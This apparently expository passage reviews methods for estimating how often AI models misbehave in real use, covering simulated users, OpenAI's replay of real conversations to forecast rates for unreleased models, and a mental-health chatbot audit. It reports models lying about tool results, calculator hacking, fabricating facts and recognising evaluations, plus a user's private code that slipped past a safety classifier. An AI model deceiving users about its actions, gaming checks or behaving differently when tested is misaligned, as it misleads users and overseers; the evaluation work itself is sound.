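*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) measured the average distance between users' attributes and found that a random sample of real conversations from WildChat was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets. But WildChat was large enough to select a more diverse subset from. Average distance is also a poor guide to rare cases. If 1% of conversations are unusual, only about 2% of pairs include an unusual one, so removing them all would barely change the average.

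### Simulated users

A longer test needs a user who reacts to what the system does. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with people in WildChat, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and gave feedback. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

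The best simulator on coding had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.25 from real users. The best on writing had a divergence of 0.47, excluding a simulator trained on WildChat. Two matched sets of real users differed by only 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The best coding simulator rarely reproduced terse, businesslike messages and added thanks and greetings that real users seldom wrote. Mixing two simulators reduced the coding divergence only to 0.23. Each simulator was given the goal of a real conversation, so tests with invented goals could differ even more from real use.

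The gap between simulated and real users affects measured failure rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people, but only 22.2% of the time with the simulator that gave it the highest success rate.

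The error can go the other way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped similar tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Chance may explain part of the gap between 0% and 31%, because an agent with a 30% chance of success on a task would fail all five runs about one time in six. The simulator's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points).

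Simulators are hard to check. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of checks on ten deliberately introduced faults, such as a simulated user that approves broken work or favours one agent. Of four existing sets, three caught five or six faults each, and the fourth, adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, caught none. A new set caught all ten, but its designers already knew which faults the older ones had missed.

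Running a narrow simulator for longer may not broaden its coverage. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared nine collections of counselling dialogues with a human reference collection. The conversations in all nine followed less varied paths than the human ones. According to the paper, generating more of them may vary the wording without adding new kinds of conversation.

These comparisons involve hundreds or thousands of conversations, which is enough to show that generated inputs miss common behaviour but too few to measure how much they under-sample something that one user in a million does.

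### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests an unreleased model on real conversations instead of invented inputs. Williams and colleagues cut off a conversation with an existing model after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content or unhealthy interactions, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of replies that show each behaviour is the forecast for real conversations with the new model, which the same graders check after release.

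The project used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal mistakes the graders make consistently. A good forecast therefore shows that the method can predict the graders' labels, even if some of those labels are wrong.

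The sample excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. People who plan to misuse a model may prefer a temporary chat or the API, so the sample may under-represent the conversations that matter most.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would make the measured rate wrong even if the mix of topics were realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as evaluations. Some of the conventional evaluations were exam questions and coding benchmarks, which are easy to recognise.

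### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
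| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Across all the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 was very accurate. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. Both methods covered 13 large changes over three releases. The simulation was right on 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts on 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer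 to the prompts, so the test couldn't detect any change. With small changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16, and for GPT-5.4 alone both were right on 7 of 9.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are always a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

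The formal tests for GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses and their first forecasts before the release. They revised the forecasts after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was already public by then, but they had not yet looked at its results.

The first hypothesis, that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2, failed (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, largely because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The paper points out that the simulation won on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which those will be.

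The second hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than Challenging Prompts. It did so for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but the authors don't treat this as a confirmed prediction because they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results. The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 0.003%, and their audit found none.

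### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This gives

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / actual rate).

The first factor measures the error from a shift in inputs by comparing the same model in the same simulated environment on old and new inputs. The second measures the error from the environment by comparing the simulation with the real product on the same kind of inputs. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the estimate too high and the other makes it too low.

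With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The suspected main cause is that the software for running the model differed from the production version, a problem that has since been fixed.

Neither heavier-tailed noise nor a more varied set of prompts would have fixed this forecast. Testers should rerun a released model on its own traffic and check whether the test reproduces the known rates before they attribute a low count to a light-tailed generator.

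The other forecasts for GPT-5.4 don't follow the pattern of a thin tail either. The four that were wrong by more than a factor of 2 were all too low, as expected with a thin tail, but the errors didn't grow steadily with rarity. The forecast for fabricated facts, the most common behaviour, was too low by a factor of 2.5, while the forecast for evaluation awareness, the rarest, was slightly too high. This is only a rough check, because the behaviours are not successive levels on one scale of severity. All of them also occurred more often than once in 50,000 replies, so the results don't rule out a thin tail at much lower rates.

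Input shift may have been small because the models were similar and were released only months apart. A test with older inputs gives some idea of the effect of a larger shift. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. The WildChat predictions were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

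Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's logs, so that is a useful but imprecise substitute. They usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Environment error is harder to avoid with agents, because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second language model imitated the tools. A third model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Guessing would give 50%. An imitator that succeeds on ordinary sessions may still not reproduce rare tool failures at the right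 rate, and Williams and colleagues note that such failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

### Rare harms in real conversations

Even a sample of real traffic can be too small to show rare behaviours. The 0.003% in the third hypothesis is the detection limit of the audit, which was designed to catch new behaviours that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in one in 35,000 conversations (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten unknown behaviours at or above this rate, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. A behaviour just below the limit could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

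The calculation also assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release. If testers already have a grader for a behaviour and none of the 700,000 conversations shows it, the zero-event limit is lower, at about one in 230,000.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs several of the paper's authors. Every model tested scored close to 100% on two standard sets of unsafe requests. The audit also covered 20,000 real conversations. A language model flagged those that might involve suicide or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found only three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had given no crisis resources.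 After allowing for cases that the flagging model might have missed, the paper estimates a failure rate of 0.015% to 0.028% of all conversations.

To check this estimate, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found no failures, which puts an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm, and finding no failures in six is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% for conversations of that kind.

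The audit also found language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. The user's later messages, written only in this code, didn't trigger the safety classifier.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for that selection, which would combine real inputs with importance sampling. This could considerably lower the detection limit for harms that existing conversations can trigger. It would not help with requests that people will make only after a new model or tool gives them a reason to, because no earlier conversation contains them.
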